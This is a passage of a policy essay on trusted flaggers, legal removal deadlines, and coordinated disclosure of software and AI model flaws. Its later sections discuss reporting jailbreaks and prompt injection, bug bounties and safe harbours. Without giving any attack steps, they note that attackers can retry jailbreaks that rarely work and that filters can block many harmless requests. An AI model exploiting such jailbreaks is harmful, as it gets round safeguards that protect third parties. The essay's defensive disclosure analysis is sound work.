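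Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often. They base this on participants' accounts and did not compare removal times before and after accreditation. Some of these participants found the new forms slower than the emails they replaced. The study therefore has stronger evidence that the status creates extra work for flaggers than that it makes platforms act faster.

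Point de Contact wants a dedicated fund for trusted flaggers. Public money can ease the shortage but may again raise the question of state influence. REspect! im Netz's *Ergebnisse der Tätigkeit als Trusted Flagger im Jahr 2025* (2026) lists grants from a German federal ministry and the Bavarian state for the youth foundation's reporting service. Flaggers also take personal risks. According to heise online, the United States imposed sanctions on two HateAid activists, and REspect!, Germany's first trusted flagger, faced hatred and defamation. An organisation that reports on powerful AI companies would need to budget for legal and personal protection as well as testing.

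### What platforms must record

There are three public records of what happens to trusted flaggers' notices: the flaggers' annual reports, the platforms' transparency reports, and a European Commission database to which platforms send individual decisions.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform's transparency report to give the number of notices it received, broken down by type of allegedly illegal content, and the number that came from trusted flaggers. For notices as a whole, the platform must also report what action it took, whether it relied on the law or on its own terms, how many notices it processed by automated means and the median time it took to act. The article's wording does not require a separate median for trusted flaggers' notices. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the platform acted on those notices faster than on notices from ordinary users.

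Transparency reports can show what share of notices comes from trusted flaggers. Euroconsumers puts it at 0.1%, a figure that appears to come from the Commission, since it stands next to phrases quoted from the draft guidelines. This share is a poor measure of how much illegal content flaggers find, because one notice may cover a single comment or, in Debunk.org's case, a network of pages. Giving flaggers priority probably delays other notices very little, since only about one notice in a thousand moves to the front of the queue.

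When a platform restricts content or an account, it generally has to give the affected user a statement of reasons. Online platforms must also send these statements to the Commission, which publishes them in the DSA transparency database. Nordot's *Companies see backlog in DSA transparency database* reported in June 2024 that the duty had applied to all platforms since February of that year. In principle, a trusted flagger should be able to find the results of its own notices by searching the database for decisions that platforms attribute to trusted flaggers.

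Sekwenz and colleagues showed participants these entries, and several could not reconcile them with their own records. One thought perhaps fewer than ten of its reports were in the database, although it had sent dozens. Another said the figures did not reflect reality.

This is partly because the database collects statements about restrictions, so a notice that the platform rejects or ignores normally leaves no entry. Nobody can therefore calculate a removal rate from it. The Act also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons, so platforms need not submit their decisions on much of the mass scam advertising that flaggers such as Debunk.org report.

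Another reason participants suggested is that platforms treat a flagger's legal complaint as a report of a community guidelines breach. HateAid reports only content that it considers illegal under German law, but of the 271 items that platforms removed, they told HateAid that 203 had broken their community guidelines. On Facebook the figure was 169 of 172. A platform can remove content under its own guidelines and still credit the flagger, but if it doesn't give that credit, the removal looks like routine moderation.

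Platforms usually removed content worldwide if it broke their own guidelines, but blocked it only in Germany if it broke German law alone. A flagger may therefore prefer to report content under the guidelines, even though this makes its work harder to trace. A flagger who cites the law may still get an answer based on the platform's own rules. One participant told Sekwenz and colleagues that, after receiving reports that content was illegal under specific laws, platforms replied that it did not violate their terms, which did not address whether it was illegal.

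Information can also get lost. Some flaggers typed additional links into a free-text box to get around Meta's limit of 20, and workshop participants worried that these links would not appear in Meta's confirmation or the public database. An AI developer could similarly lose the connection between a report and its fix if it handled a reported jailbreak as part of a general filter update. A reference number that stays with the report until the developer closes it would prevent this, and Meta's portal already gives HateAid such numbers.

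### When the clock starts

Flaggers and platforms have no agreed way to measure the priority that Article 22 requires. Participants in the workshop debated whether to measure response time from when a flagger submits a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. If a flagger sends a notice at nine on Monday morning, and the platform confirms receipt at nine on Wednesday morning and removes the content at noon that day, the response time is 51 hours under the first method, but the platform can use the second to report three.

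Counting time from submission is fairer to the victim, because the content stays online while the notice waits for an acknowledgement. But the flagger has to prove when it submitted the notice, and some platforms send no confirmation. Also, if a flagger has 60 links and the form accepts only 20 at a time, the count for the last 20 links may start hours after the flagger found them, and the platform may act on some links in a batch before the rest.

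The end point can also be unclear. A platform may decide to remove content some time before it disappears, or may remove it without telling the flagger. One participant described large pages that platforms had taken down three times and restored each time after a challenge. Each page would count as a success in a record that stopped at the first removal.

Debunk.org found that Meta took an average of 75.4 hours after submission to reach a formal decision on a report. Weekly averages ranged from 7.4 hours, in a week with 76 reports, to 332.8 hours, or nearly two weeks, in a week with ten. The volume of Debunk.org's reports therefore does not explain the slowest week. In one scheme Debunk.org investigated, individual advertisements often ran for only six to 15 hours, so many would have ended long before a decision that took the average time, though removing the pages behind them could still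 prevent further advertisements.

Speed alone is a poor guide to whether a platform handled notices carefully. X answered 77% of HateAid's notices within an hour, while Facebook processed 73% within a day but agreed with HateAid much more often. A very quick reply may come from a well-staffed team or from software. One of Sekwenz and colleagues' interviewees suspected that the answers were automated.

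To know whether a platform gave priority to a trusted flagger's notices, an outsider would have to compare them with ordinary users' notices about the same type of content on the same platform in the same period. A simple comparison of averages could mislead, because flaggers may take on harder cases. Some people go to a flagger only after their own complaints have failed, which may happen because the content is difficult to judge.

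e-Enfance wants platforms to acknowledge notices immediately, state the longest time they will take and give reasons for every decision, including a decision to do nothing. The acknowledgement would settle much of the argument about the starting time, provided the platform sent it automatically on receipt. A channel for AI models would need a further timestamp, for when the developer reproduced the behaviour or gave up trying, since a developer can acknowledge a report within seconds and then leave it untested for weeks.

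### What a low removal rate can mean

A removal rate depends heavily on what the flagger counts. HateAid's was 65% of all the items it reported, and 91% of those on which the platform decided whether the content was illegal. If items blocked only in Germany are not counted as removed, the rate falls to 52% of all reported items. All three figures are correct, so a company could choose the one that suited it.

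Flaggers most often blame platform neglect when their notices fail, and in some cases there is good evidence for it. Some pornography sites don't reply at all to notices about intimate images, so the difficulty of the legal judgement doesn't explain their inaction. AliExpress would also struggle to claim legal doubt about a toy that is banned from sale in the EU. Of the 149 items that HateAid reported without success, platforms never reached a decision on 107 and judged only 28 lawful.

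Companies may have a financial reason to be slow. Debunk.org cites a Reuters report on internal documents in which Meta projected that up to 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. But Meta took down almost everything Debunk.org reported, so this interest did not lead it to refuse good notices. It would better explain delay, or a failure to look for scams before others found them.

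The European Commission can act on poor reporting tools. It announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had committed to give Facebook and Instagram users easily accessible ways to report illegal content and to complain about moderation decisions. Better tools should reduce the number of notices that fail because of the reporting form, but companies can still disagree with a notice.

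Weak notices could produce the same low rate. A flagger may send the wrong link, leave out the context or misread the law. Platforms told HateAid that they could not decide on 14 items, only 3% of what it sent, because they could not find the content or the notice lacked clear reasons. The character limits may have caused some of these failures. Most other flaggers have no comparable public breakdown.

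In other cases the law is uncertain. A participant who worked on intellectual property told Sekwenz and colleagues that their organisation had a very high success rate, and that such cases are more clear-cut than those involving political content. Another participant often struggled to judge legality when the content only alluded to something outside it. Legal uncertainty may also explain X's low removal rate for e-Enfance's notices. X answered all 65 notices and removed 15 items, so the low rate reflects decisions to leave content up rather than a failure to respond. The figures don't show whether X made those decisions carefully.

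Appeals offer some evidence of whether the platforms' refusals were correct. HateAid challenged 13 refusals, ten of them at X, through the platforms' internal complaints systems and won two. The platforms may have been right about the other 11, but each company was reviewing its own decision and may have repeated its mistake. A ruling by an outside body would be more informative.

A high removal rate is just as ambiguous, because platforms may be deferring to the flagger and removing lawful speech, a risk EFF (2026) warns about. Debunk.org's evidence about scam networks makes its 99.8% removal rate plausible. The same rate for notices about insults would be a reason to check whether platforms were reviewing the notices before acting on them.

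To separate these explanations, platforms and flaggers would have to publish more than totals. For each notice, they would need to record the type of content, the law cited, and the times of submission, acknowledgement and decision. They would also need to record the outcome: worldwide removal, a national block, a finding that the content was lawful, a complaint that the notice was incomplete, or no reply. If the platform later restored the content, the record should show that too. Flaggers already keep much of this information in spreadsheets and could publish it without naming victims or reproducing the illegal material.

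If a platform neglected notices, it would leave some unanswered, take a long time over others, and give different answers to nearly identical ones. If one flagger's notices were weak, several platforms would ask it for the same missing information, while other flaggers in its field would have fewer problems. If platforms had legal doubts, they would give reasons for their refusals, which would be concentrated in particular types of content, whoever sent the notices. These patterns could overlap, since a neglectful platform can also send a standard request for more information.

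Lawyers who know the relevant national law could help with those cases by reviewing a random sample of notices and the reported content, without knowing who sent the notices or what the platform decided. If they found most of the rejected items clearly illegal, the platform would have to explain its decisions. If they could not decide because the notices left out necessary facts, the flagger would have to improve its notices. If the lawyers had all the facts but still disagreed with one another, a low removal rate would not prove that either the platform or the flagger had done its job badly.

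## Legal deadlines for removing content

Article 22 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide on trusted flaggers' notices "without undue delay" but sets no specific time limit. Three other laws set one. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which the Digital Services Act has since replaced, covered criminal posts on social networks. The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since 2022, covers companies that host user uploads. The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown.

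| | German law (2017 text) | EU terrorist content regulation | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the clock | Users and complaints bodies | A national authority | The person shown, or a representative |
| What starts it | Receipt of a complaint | Receipt of an order | Receipt of a valid request |
| Time limit | 24 hours if manifestly illegal, otherwise usually seven days | One hour | 48 hours |
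| What the company assesses first | Whether the content is illegal | Almost nothing | Whether the request is valid |
| Maximum fine | €50 million, for systematic failures | 4% of global revenue, for regular failures | $53,088 per violation |

### What each law demands

The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) applied to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. A platform could take longer than seven days to decide whether to remove content if the decision depended on facts, such as whether a claim about somebody was false. It could then ask the person who had posted the claim to respond. It could also pass a hard case to a recognised outside body with independent analysts, if the platform agreed to accept that body's decision.

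Commsrisk, a trade website, pointed out that the 24-hour limit for manifestly illegal posts meant a network had to look at every complaint within hours of receiving it, because otherwise it might find those posts too late. An AI developer with different deadlines for grave and minor jailbreaks would also have to read every report quickly.

Compliance depended more on a platform's procedure than on getting every decision right. A platform had to explain its decisions to the complainant and the user, keep removed content for ten weeks as evidence, and have its management check complaint handling every month. An early draft would have allowed a fine for a single violation, but the final law targeted systematic errors. Before fining a platform over content it had left up, the authority had to get a court ruling that the content was illegal. Germany fined Facebook for making its complaint form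 too hard to find, according to the research group The Future of Free Speech (2023). The 2017 text set no fine for sending a false complaint or for removing a lawful post.

Under the EU regulation, a member of the public can report content to an authority, but the report does not trigger the removal deadline. If the authority decides the material is terrorist content, it orders the host to remove it or block it throughout the EU. The EU's rights agency, FRA, explains that the host can challenge the order only after complying, and that the few grounds for delay are unrelated to the nature of the content. Users learn of the removal and can contest it, according to The Brussels Times' *Online terrorist content to be removed within hour under new EU regulation*.

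If a host receives two orders within 12 months, the authority can also designate it as "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take extra measures, such as new tools for finding and removing such material.

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, the deadline for removing an intimate image starts when an individual requests its removal. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists the requirements for a valid request, which are a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act's removal rules, the platform must then remove the image and any identical copies it knows of (FTC 2026). People who post such images can face criminal penalties, and platforms that fail to comply face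 civil ones, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act does not appear to set a separate penalty for a false request.

### How fast companies acted

EU countries issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' report on the European Commission's evaluation of the regulation (*EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*, 2026). Up to April 2025, hosts took the content down after 92% of orders, including any removals that missed the one-hour limit. Officials told FRA that hosts mostly met that limit, but also described delays ranging from 15 minutes to a couple of days. Some considered anything up to 24 hours acceptable.

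A few countries issue most of the removal orders. By the end of 2023, only six member states had issued any, for a total of at least 349, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany's federal police issued 249 in 2023 and 482 in 2024 (heise online's *Combating terrorism* (2025)), while Ireland issued only one in 2025, its first (Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*). Most knowledge of how the one-hour rule works therefore comes from a few authorities and the companies that receive their orders.

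WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, published the most detailed national study, *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online*, in July 2026. The study drew on interviews with 28 people, a document review and two workshops, and compared the Dutch system with those of Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Dutch authority, the ATKM, issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and hosts obeyed almost all of them on time. The ATKM imposed no fines.

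Most of the delay came before the one-hour deadline began. The content can stay online while ATKM staff search for it by hand, assess it, and ask the police whether removing it would compromise an investigation. Experts interviewed by FRA said some authorities also save up items and send them together, so a host may have one hour to deal with a whole batch. A company can therefore consistently meet the deadline even though the public could see the material for much longer than an hour.

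The German law required platforms that received more than 100 complaints a year to publish figures every six months on how many removals they made within 24 hours, 48 hours, a week or longer. The figures had to be broken down by whether the complaint came from a complaints body or an ordinary user. But the first reports covered the first half of 2018, after the law had taken effect, so they could not show how quickly platforms would have acted without it. The German government (2020) wrote in a draft amendment that the law's approach "has generally proven itself", but this was a government's assessment of its own country's law, not an independent test.

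The Commission's monitoring rounds on hate speech tested a deadline that carried no fine. Under the 2016 code of conduct, companies promised to review most valid notices within 24 hours, and civil society groups periodically reported posts to check how they responded. The groups sent some notices as trusted reporters and the rest through the channels open to ordinary users, so the Commission could compare how platforms treated the two. A difference in removal rates would be hard to interpret, because the groups did not assign posts to the two routes at random. They also reported only posts they believed to be illegal, so the Commission could learn whether platforms neglected notices, but not how much lawful speech they removed.

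In Germany, according to the evaluation that van de Kerkhof cites, platforms removed only a slightly larger share of the content reported by complaints bodies than of the content reported by individual users.

There is still little evidence on the US Take It Down Act. Shortly before the Act began to bind platforms on 19 May 2026, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In one version of the letter, the FTC said the site had failed to give people a way to request removal, but added that this was not a formal finding that the site had broken the law (FTC). In September the agency was still inviting complaints about platforms that had not acted after 48 hours (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't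 take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the Act yet.

There seem to be no public figures yet on how many removal requests platforms receive, how many they reject and how many of the images they remove are lawful. Platforms could start to fill this gap by giving each request a number and telling the victim how it is progressing, as the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests.

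### How much lawful content came down

Neither the 92% figure for EU orders nor the German removal rates measure wrongful removal, because neither involved checking whether the content companies removed was lawful.

The Dutch evaluation found no sign that the ATKM was systematically removing lawful content. Several people normally review each item, and they must consider freedom of expression. The ATKM estimates that it excludes about three-quarters of the content flagged to it, either because the content is troubling but doesn't clearly meet the legal definition or because it is already gone.

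But no court has checked these judgements, because nobody has lodged an objection or appeal against a Dutch order. This could be because the orders were sound, or because people who lose a post see little point in fighting a counterterrorism authority. FRA found practical obstacles to challenging removals and limited incentives to try.

The evaluators also mention making the ATKM a trusted flagger as one way to deal with extremist posts that fall short of the definition. This would conflict with the Commission's draft guidelines, because the ATKM can order removals, and it would achieve little where the posts are lawful.

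FRA's study is better evidence of how mistakes could happen than of how often they do. The agency interviewed 62 experts from authorities, hosting companies, universities and civil society, and it does not claim they represent the whole EU. One company always removes the content first and reviews it afterwards. Some large companies try to review it first but usually run out of time, while smaller ones tend to trust the authority. An employee of one small host said the risk of a fine could discourage such companies from questioning an order.

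Officials told FRA that Arabic content is difficult to assess because a word can have many meanings and dialects differ. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that about 84% of the orders sent through its system up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content and about 13% right-wing extremism. This imbalance does not prove bias, because jihadist groups carried out the deadliest attacks in the EU in 2024 and their material is often easier to recognise. But it means that authorities' mistakes are likely to harm Muslims and Arabic speakers more than other people.

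German federal police wrongly accused a hosting company of spreading child abuse material, according to *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026). The accusation concerned two legal YouTube videos that the police had evidently not checked, and they admitted the error only after a journalist asked about it. Nothing suggests that this was an order under the terrorism regulation, but if such an order contained a similar mistake, the host would have to remove the content before it could object.

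Platforms in Germany left up more than four-fifths of the content reported to them, which is evidence against the fear that they would delete whatever anyone reported. But a low removal rate can still include many mistakes. Suppose users report 100 posts, ten of which are illegal, and the platform removes those ten along with six lawful ones. It has left up 84 of the posts, but more than a third of its removals are mistakes.

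Platforms also make many mistakes when they have no fixed deadline. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found more than 1,700 company decisions to be wrong. Users appeal both removals and decisions to leave posts up, so the total does not show which mistake is more common. It is also a poor guide to platforms' ordinary decisions, because people appeal mainly when they think they have a case.

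More data exist on terrorist content because the regulation requires hosts and authorities to publish yearly reports. The dataset *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation* collects these reports but comes with a warning that each publisher counts differently, so readers cannot safely compare companies' totals.

### Do one-sided penalties lead to over-removal?

The main argument against short deadlines is that companies will remove content when in doubt if they can be fined for leaving illegal content up but not for taking lawful content down.

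A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. If an item has probability *p* of being illegal, the fine for leaving up an illegal item is *F*, and removing a lawful item costs the company *C*, then the expected cost is *pF* for leaving the item up and (1 − *p*)*C* for removing it. Removal is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *F*). If the fine is $53,088, as in the US, and a wrongful removal costs the company $50 in lost goodwill (an invented figure), the company saves money by removing anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If only one in a hundred failures to remove an illegal item leads to a fine, the threshold rises to about 9%. A short deadline adds to the problem because the company has less time to estimate *p*.

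The German law weakened this incentive. A platform that left up one illegal post faced little risk of a fine, and it could take more time over a disputed fact or send a hard case to outside experts. Platforms rejected most complaints, which is consistent with that design, though many complaints may simply have been poor.

Under the EU regulation, a host must comply with an order, so the incentive mostly affects what it does before receiving one. Authorities often begin with a referral, which asks a host to check content against its own rules and leaves the decision to the host. They sent almost 190,000 referrals while issuing 3,400 orders, or more than 50 for every order. According to the Commission's 2024 report, as published by EU Monitor, hosts have become more responsive to referrals. Some of FRA's interviewees worry that hosts remove the content without properly assessing it because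 they expect an order to follow if they refuse. Hosts may be dealing with terrorist content faster and also removing more lawful posts. Referrals lack the safeguards that come with orders, so any widespread over-removal would be more likely to result from referrals. The Dutch evaluation offers little help on this point because the ATKM uses only orders.

The incentive to remove lawful images should be strongest under the US law, which lets private individuals trigger the removal deadline and sets a fine for each violation. So far there is too little evidence to tell whether platforms are doing so.

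Supporters of fixed deadlines reply that companies ignore open-ended duties. *Digital rulebook wins flagged by EU Commission as pressure rises* (Tar, 2026) reports that the Commission told EU lawmakers compliance with the Digital Services Act remains unsatisfactory, despite the law's "significant impact". Trusted flaggers' results for 2025 partly support the reply. Pornography sites left most of HateAid's notices unanswered, but X answered most of those it received within an hour without a fixed deadline.

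EU orders have a 92% removal rate, higher than the rates for trusted flaggers' notices, but this comparison doesn't show that the deadline caused the difference. An authority assesses the content before issuing an order, and the host has to obey. Platforms may reject trusted flaggers' notices, which are often about insults or harassment, where the law is less clear. A fair test would compare similar notices to similar companies with and without a time limit, and none of these evaluations did that.

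A deadline also does little if nobody can enforce it. The Dutch evaluators found that hosts with no office or representative in Europe were hard to reach. Some of the websites that the FTC warned had no removal process at all, despite the 48-hour limit. Deadlines probably make the most difference to companies that have a working process and something to lose but would otherwise delay handling complaints.

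Experts in every group FRA interviewed accepted the need to act very quickly when footage of an attack is spreading. Some doubted that all terrorist content was so urgent, and national courts had already struck down a similar one-hour rule. The officials who tolerated delays of up to a day evidently did not treat every order as an emergency either. Urgency varies at least as much between reports about AI models. A developer could acknowledge any report within an hour, but if it had to fix every jailbreak that quickly, it would often have to switch off the feature concerned.

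## Reporting flaws in software and in AI models

Under coordinated disclosure, a security researcher reports a software flaw privately to the maker and publishes it once the maker has had time to fix it. Researchers usually allow weeks or months, whereas platform laws allow only hours. Often no law sets the deadline, and a maker that misses it faces publicity rather than a fine.

### From private report to publication

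The curl project makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet. The tool runs in phones, cars, televisions and printers, so an attacker who learned of a serious flaw before a fix was ready could reach a very large number of devices.

Researchers report flaws in curl through HackerOne, a platform that manages security reports for companies and software projects. At first only the reporter and curl's security team can see the report. *The pressure*, by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, describes the work that follows. The team checks whether the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, writes a fix, finds out when the flaw entered the code and drafts a public advisory. It discusses all this with the reporter.

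Stenberg's team gives each confirmed flaw one of four severity levels, from low to critical. Many other software makers use CVSS, a standard formula for scoring a flaw's severity from its features, but the team doesn't believe in it. Each flaw also gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

In October 2026, Stenberg announced that a new version of curl, due on 14 October, would fix 22 flaws (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The curl team had brought the release forward by a few weeks because it rated one of the reported flaws high severity. Stenberg kept the details of that flaw secret until the release, but planned to warn software distributors and paying customers beforehand.

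Some researchers give every maker the same deadline to fix a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team allows another 30 days for people to install the update, as Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains.

Most makers meet the 90-day deadline. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public table listed 57 reports from 2026 that makers had closed, 54 of them within 90 days. The median time to close a report was 42 days. Another 44 reports were open but not yet due, and six had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of those six concerned Android and Pixel products made by Google, which also runs Project Zero, and two of them dated from 17 March.

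A fix also has to reach users. A chip maker may correct a flaw months before phone manufacturers include the fix in their own updates. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device. Since July 2025 the team has therefore announced each report within about a week of sending it, giving the maker, the product and the date but no technical details. Companies that depend on the product then know to ask about a fix.

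A similar public notice could help with AI models. If Barton-Cooper had been able to register his jailbreak report to xAI this way, outsiders could have seen when the company received it, but not how the jailbreak worked.

### When one flaw affects many makers

Thousands of Windows applications include a copy of curl's code. In 2026 a large US power company found an outdated copy on its computers and asked the curl team to update it. The team could not, because only the people who had built that copy knew how to replace it without breaking the application.

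A coordination centre helps when a flaw affects many companies' products. It takes a single report, identifies the companies affected, tells them privately and agrees a publication date with them. Without a common date, the first company to publish a fix could show attackers how to exploit the other companies' products.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks, partly so that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

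AI models share flaws too, often because developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one company's bug.

### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes bringing these practices to AI. Its 34 authors come from organisations including universities, Google, Microsoft and HackerOne. The paper recommends that researchers submit standard flaw reports, that developers run disclosure programmes with legal protection, and that the industry coordinate on flaws that carry over between models.

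Longpre, Appel and their co-authors count biased answers, invented facts and other unwanted behaviour as flaws, as well as security bugs, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Longpre and Appel want developers to replace the usual email address with a system that lets researchers submit a report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the problem. The developer would publish rules for testing, and researchers would agree not to harm real users or invade their privacy.

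In return, developers would offer a safe harbour from legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the testing rules. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre) had argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. The 2025 proposal therefore also asks for protection against punitive account bans (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, 2025).

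The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set publication dates for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also urges governments to explore disclosure frameworks for developers and to prioritize buying AI systems that outsiders have tested.

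A centre that stored reports of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that some of the same researchers released in 2026, avoids this risk by not keeping reports. The reporter creates a file, then downloads it or chooses who should receive it.

### What a flaw report contains

The example below is invented and describes a harmless fault, in which a model sometimes replies in English to questions written in Welsh. The example's fields follow the 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI.

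| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Example Model 2.1, on the developer's website, used from the UK |
| Time of testing | 3 November 2026, 10:00 to 11:30 |
| What happens | The model answers a Welsh question in English |
| How to reproduce it | Open a new conversation and ask in Welsh when the library opens |
| How often it happens | 12 of 50 tries |
| Policy it breaks | The developer's promise to answer in the user's language |
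| Harm so far | None known |
| Possible malicious use | None known |
| Other systems | 3 of 50 tries on another company's model |
| Publication | Not public, and no plans to publish |

A coordinator can see from the entry for other systems that a second company needs to see the report. The publication entry affects urgency, since a developer has less time to fix a flaw that attackers can already read about. But of the 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed for FLARE-AI, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about publication.

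People who report flaws want short forms, but those who receive the reports want detail. Existing forms range from seven to 53 fields. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. It shows questions about malicious use only where such use is plausible. One submission can go to dozens of developers, databases and public agencies.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts and asked security researchers to try early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had already found. The testers pointed out unclear terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, so their work is better evidence of what a form should ask than of whether a shared form works.

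### Legal protection and reward programmes

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer and a co-author of the 2025 proposal, warns that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may not be looking for a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

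HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers, exempts them from some of its terms of service, and supports them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers testing a model's behaviour and its safeguards. HackerOne advises companies not to decide by themselves what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection after the research is done. New programmes have to switch the AI safe harbour on, whereas the older one for security research is on by default. Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change which reports a company accepts, so a company could protect people who test for jailbreaks and still refuse their reports.

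Developers have expanded their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safeguards it had not yet released, so it had a chance to fix them before the public could use the model. In 2026 OpenAI turned a temporary biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 opened alongside a proposed severity scale.

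OpenAI's more general safety bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find online. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have specific steps to fix them. The second condition suits software better than models, because some dangerous model behaviour has no specific fix.

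British authorities have cautiously supported such programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute thought the programmes could help, as disclosure does for ordinary software. According to Professional Security, the two bodies also warned that developers need sound processes for handling reports before inviting them.

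### Which flaws companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that provide models, those figures were 8% and 48%.

Companies were much more willing to accept reports about security than about a model's outputs. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded seven types of flaw.

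| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small and describe policies as they stood in August 2025, before the newer programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, the policies clearly favoured reports of flaws that harm the company itself, by exposing customer data or its own technology, over reports of jailbreaks that could help someone plan an attack, where the victim is usually a stranger.

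Eight of the companies excluded flaws because they wanted more evidence of a security impact, and seven because they considered the behaviour normal for a model. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who carries it out. This argument makes sense if a programme is meant to protect users from one another, but not if the user is asking for help to hurt somebody else.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The existing programmes are therefore weakest on the problems that most often become public.

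Policies that mentioned AI were better in other ways. Two-thirds of them offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest, and 65% told researchers when to expect a response, compared with 31%. These differences probably reflect the companies' experience with disclosure more than anything about AI, since companies with detailed policies were also more likely to mention AI. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

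### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Many software flaws appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but a model can answer the same question differently on each try. In the Welsh example, the model fails 24% of the time, so a developer who tries the question once has a 76% chance of missing the fault. Ten tries reduce that chance to about 6%. If the fault appeared in only 1% of answers, a developer would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

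The same problem makes repairs hard to verify. If the developer changes the model and then gets 50 correct answers in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports to state how often a fault occurs. Piao and colleagues found five companies that excluded flaws they could not reproduce reliably. That rule saves time, but it could exclude a jailbreak that works once in 100 tries, even though an attacker can keep trying until it works.

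Repairing an AI model can also block harmless uses. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code without affecting anything else, but an AI developer usually has to train the model further or add a filter, and either may change answers that were fine before. If the developer trained the model to reply in Welsh whenever a prompt contained Welsh words, the model might start replying in Welsh to English speakers who asked about Welsh villages.

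When dangerous requests are rare, a filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of those but also 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of every million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. A developer might accept this to block requests about chemical weapons but not requests for rude jokes, so it has to weigh the severity of a flaw against the side effects of fixing it.

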